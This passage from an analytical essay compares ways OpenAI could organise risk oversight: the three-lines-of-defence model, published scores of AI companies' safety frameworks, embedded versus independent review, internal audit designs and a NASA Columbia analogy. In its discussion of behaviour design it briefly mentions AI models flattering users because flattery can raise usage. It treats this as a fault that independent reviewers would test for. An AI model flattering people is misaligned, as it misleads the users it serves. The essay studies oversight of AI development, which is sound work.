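AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment are harder to place. Schuett suggests that AI companies should generally avoid giving second-line duties to safety, ethics, policy or governance teams, because these teams rarely see managing risk as their responsibility. The second line may therefore be a poor fit, though it may seem the obvious home for people who advise and question a company's leaders. A risk manager mainly checks whether the company is controlling the risks it faces, whereas AGI Readiness also studied matters that no company could control by itself, such as whether governments were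 prepared. OpenAI could staff all three lines well without anyone doing that research.

There is little evidence that the framework works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, three quarters of those who knew the framework said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The research on internal audit alone is somewhat better. A survey of audit chiefs at 37 multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. But the survey was small and measured perceptions, so it doesn't show that the audited units had fewer accidents.

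The framework also has known weaknesses. Second-line staff may see only what the first line chooses to show them, or become too close to the people pursuing profits. When several groups are responsible for the same risk, each may assume another is dealing with it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined how far AI companies had committed to this kind of oversight. It scored 12 companies' published safety frameworks on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI scored 35 per cent for risk governance. Anthropic scored highest, at 49 per cent, and the median was 20 per cent.

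On paper, OpenAI was much better at arranging for its leaders to receive advice than at making a senior executive responsible for managing risk. It scored 90 per cent for its Safety Advisory Group, far more than any other company scored for an advisory committee, but zero for having an executive dedicated to managing risk and zero for having a management committee for the purpose. Internal audit was weak across the industry, with seven companies scoring zero and none scoring above 50 per cent.

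Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a company could do better or worse in practice than its score. The results also predate OpenAI's 2026 reorganisations. They still suggest that other AI companies have not solved the problem, and that OpenAI would have to look to other industries for a well-tested model of independent audit.

### Which arrangement suits each job?

Behaviour design has the strongest case for being embedded in the teams that build models, because its researchers need to change the training itself. Most faults in this work are ones everybody wants to fix, and an outside team would take longer to find them.

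Flattery is an exception because it can raise usage. Someone outside post-training should therefore control at least one test for it, decide in advance what counts as failure, and be able to hold a release that fails. The researchers could still design most of the other tests. Political bias needs a similar check because people who work closely together may share assumptions about which answers are neutral. Reviewers with different politics could notice bias the team has missed.

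Research on society's readiness needs much less access to model training. Researchers can work out how to tax an economy with few human workers without seeing OpenAI's training code, but they need freedom to publish conclusions that the company dislikes. A model team would probably be the worst place for this research, because no launch depends on it and a busy manager could always postpone it. When AGI Readiness closed, Rosie Campbell could not see a place at OpenAI to continue her research of this kind.

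Some of the work can continue outside AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists 28 affiliations, none of them a company that trains frontier models. But outside work is limited by the need for access. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all among the 28, have since had to negotiate with OpenAI for access to its models and staff.

Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether OpenAI itself is ready, because they may not know how the company uses a model before releasing it or which warnings its staff have raised. An adviser on this question needs an insider's access and some protection from the executives whose preparations may be inadequate. The adviser could report directly to the board, as internal auditors do, even if much of the advice has to remain confidential.

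Explaining OpenAI's mission to staff and the public needs neither special access nor much independence. Communications or training staff can do it, and a separate team is mostly a convenience. Altman originally gave Achiam a different job, helping to keep the company faithful to its mission, and someone doing that may have to tell the chief executive that he is undermining it. Because Achiam reported to Altman, he had a good chance of being heard, but he also depended on the person he might most need to criticise.

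### Combining embedded staff with independent review

OpenAI could combine the two arrangements by keeping specialists inside the model teams and having people outside those teams review their work. In the last row of the table, the independent team could hold a release but noticed only 40 per cent of the faults that raised usage. If embedded researchers shared enough data to bring that share to 80 per cent, the chance of a fix would rise from 32 to 65 per cent. The reviewers would have the researchers' knowledge without needing approval from the researchers' manager.

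*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) analyzes possible designs for such reviews but does not study an AI company that has tried them. It distinguishes audits of models, of surrounding systems such as security and monitoring, and of governance.

A governance audit checks whether the right people make decisions with the right information. For example, an auditor could choose ten past launches, find out which warnings employees raised about each, and trace who heard them and what happened next. This mostly requires interviews and documents, so it costs less and disrupts development less than testing a model. Such an audit is close to part of the job Altman described for Mission Alignment, but unlike Achiam, the auditor would report the results to the board.

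But an auditor could find excellent procedures at a company with dangerous models. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had written policies for managing risk but failed to fix known vulnerabilities before its 2017 data breach. Governance auditors therefore need technical staff who can check whether the safeguards work.

A company also has to decide whether employees or an outside firm should do the auditing. Employees know the company, but outsiders may doubt that it can audit itself impartially. An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows less about the technology and needs access to valuable secrets. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief auditor who can bring in outside specialists. Technical staff who become auditors would need a cooling-off period before reviewing anything they had recently helped to design, so that a personality researcher, for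 example, couldn't approve her own grader.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) covers a related arrangement, in which independent assessors work inside the company. It focuses on how AI developers use AI in their own research and operations, which outsiders otherwise see very little of. Pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that such reviews are feasible and useful, but the pilots left out some safety-critical uses. None of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored included a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, so better access doesn't guarantee that the public will learn what assessors find.

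A mixed arrangement takes more resources, partly because two groups may run similar tests. Schuett argues that companies should accept too much coverage of catastrophic risks rather than leave a gap. That is sensible for a model that might attack computer networks, but fully reviewing every change to ChatGPT's greeting twice would waste time.

Delay is a more serious objection. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major AI model comes out about every 110 days. They suggest that even a rapid review, which gives only limited assurance, would take six to eight weeks, or 38 to 51 per cent of that interval. Reviewers could start during training, but the model would then change while they examined it. Frequent audits also take time from the audited teams, who have to answer questions and find documents when they could be fixing faults.

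Reorganisations can also make an audit out of date. Gomez and colleagues expect governance findings to last longest because companies seldom change who makes decisions. That is a poor assumption for OpenAI, where an audit of safety reporting lines completed in June 2026 would have been wrong by the end of July. OpenAI could instead have auditors review each reorganisation before it takes effect. The auditors could ask who will take over each task, what data those people will have, and who they can raise objections with.

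NASA's shuttle programme did something similar before the Columbia accident, when Boeing was moving its analysis of debris strikes from California to Houston. A risk assessment in October 2002 predicted that the move would make missions more dangerous because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. NASA and its main contractor wrote a plan to reduce the risk, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they did not fully carry it out. During Columbia's last flight, engineers in Houston assessed the foam strike with a computer model designed for debris 400 times smaller, and nobody asked the more experienced team in California for help.
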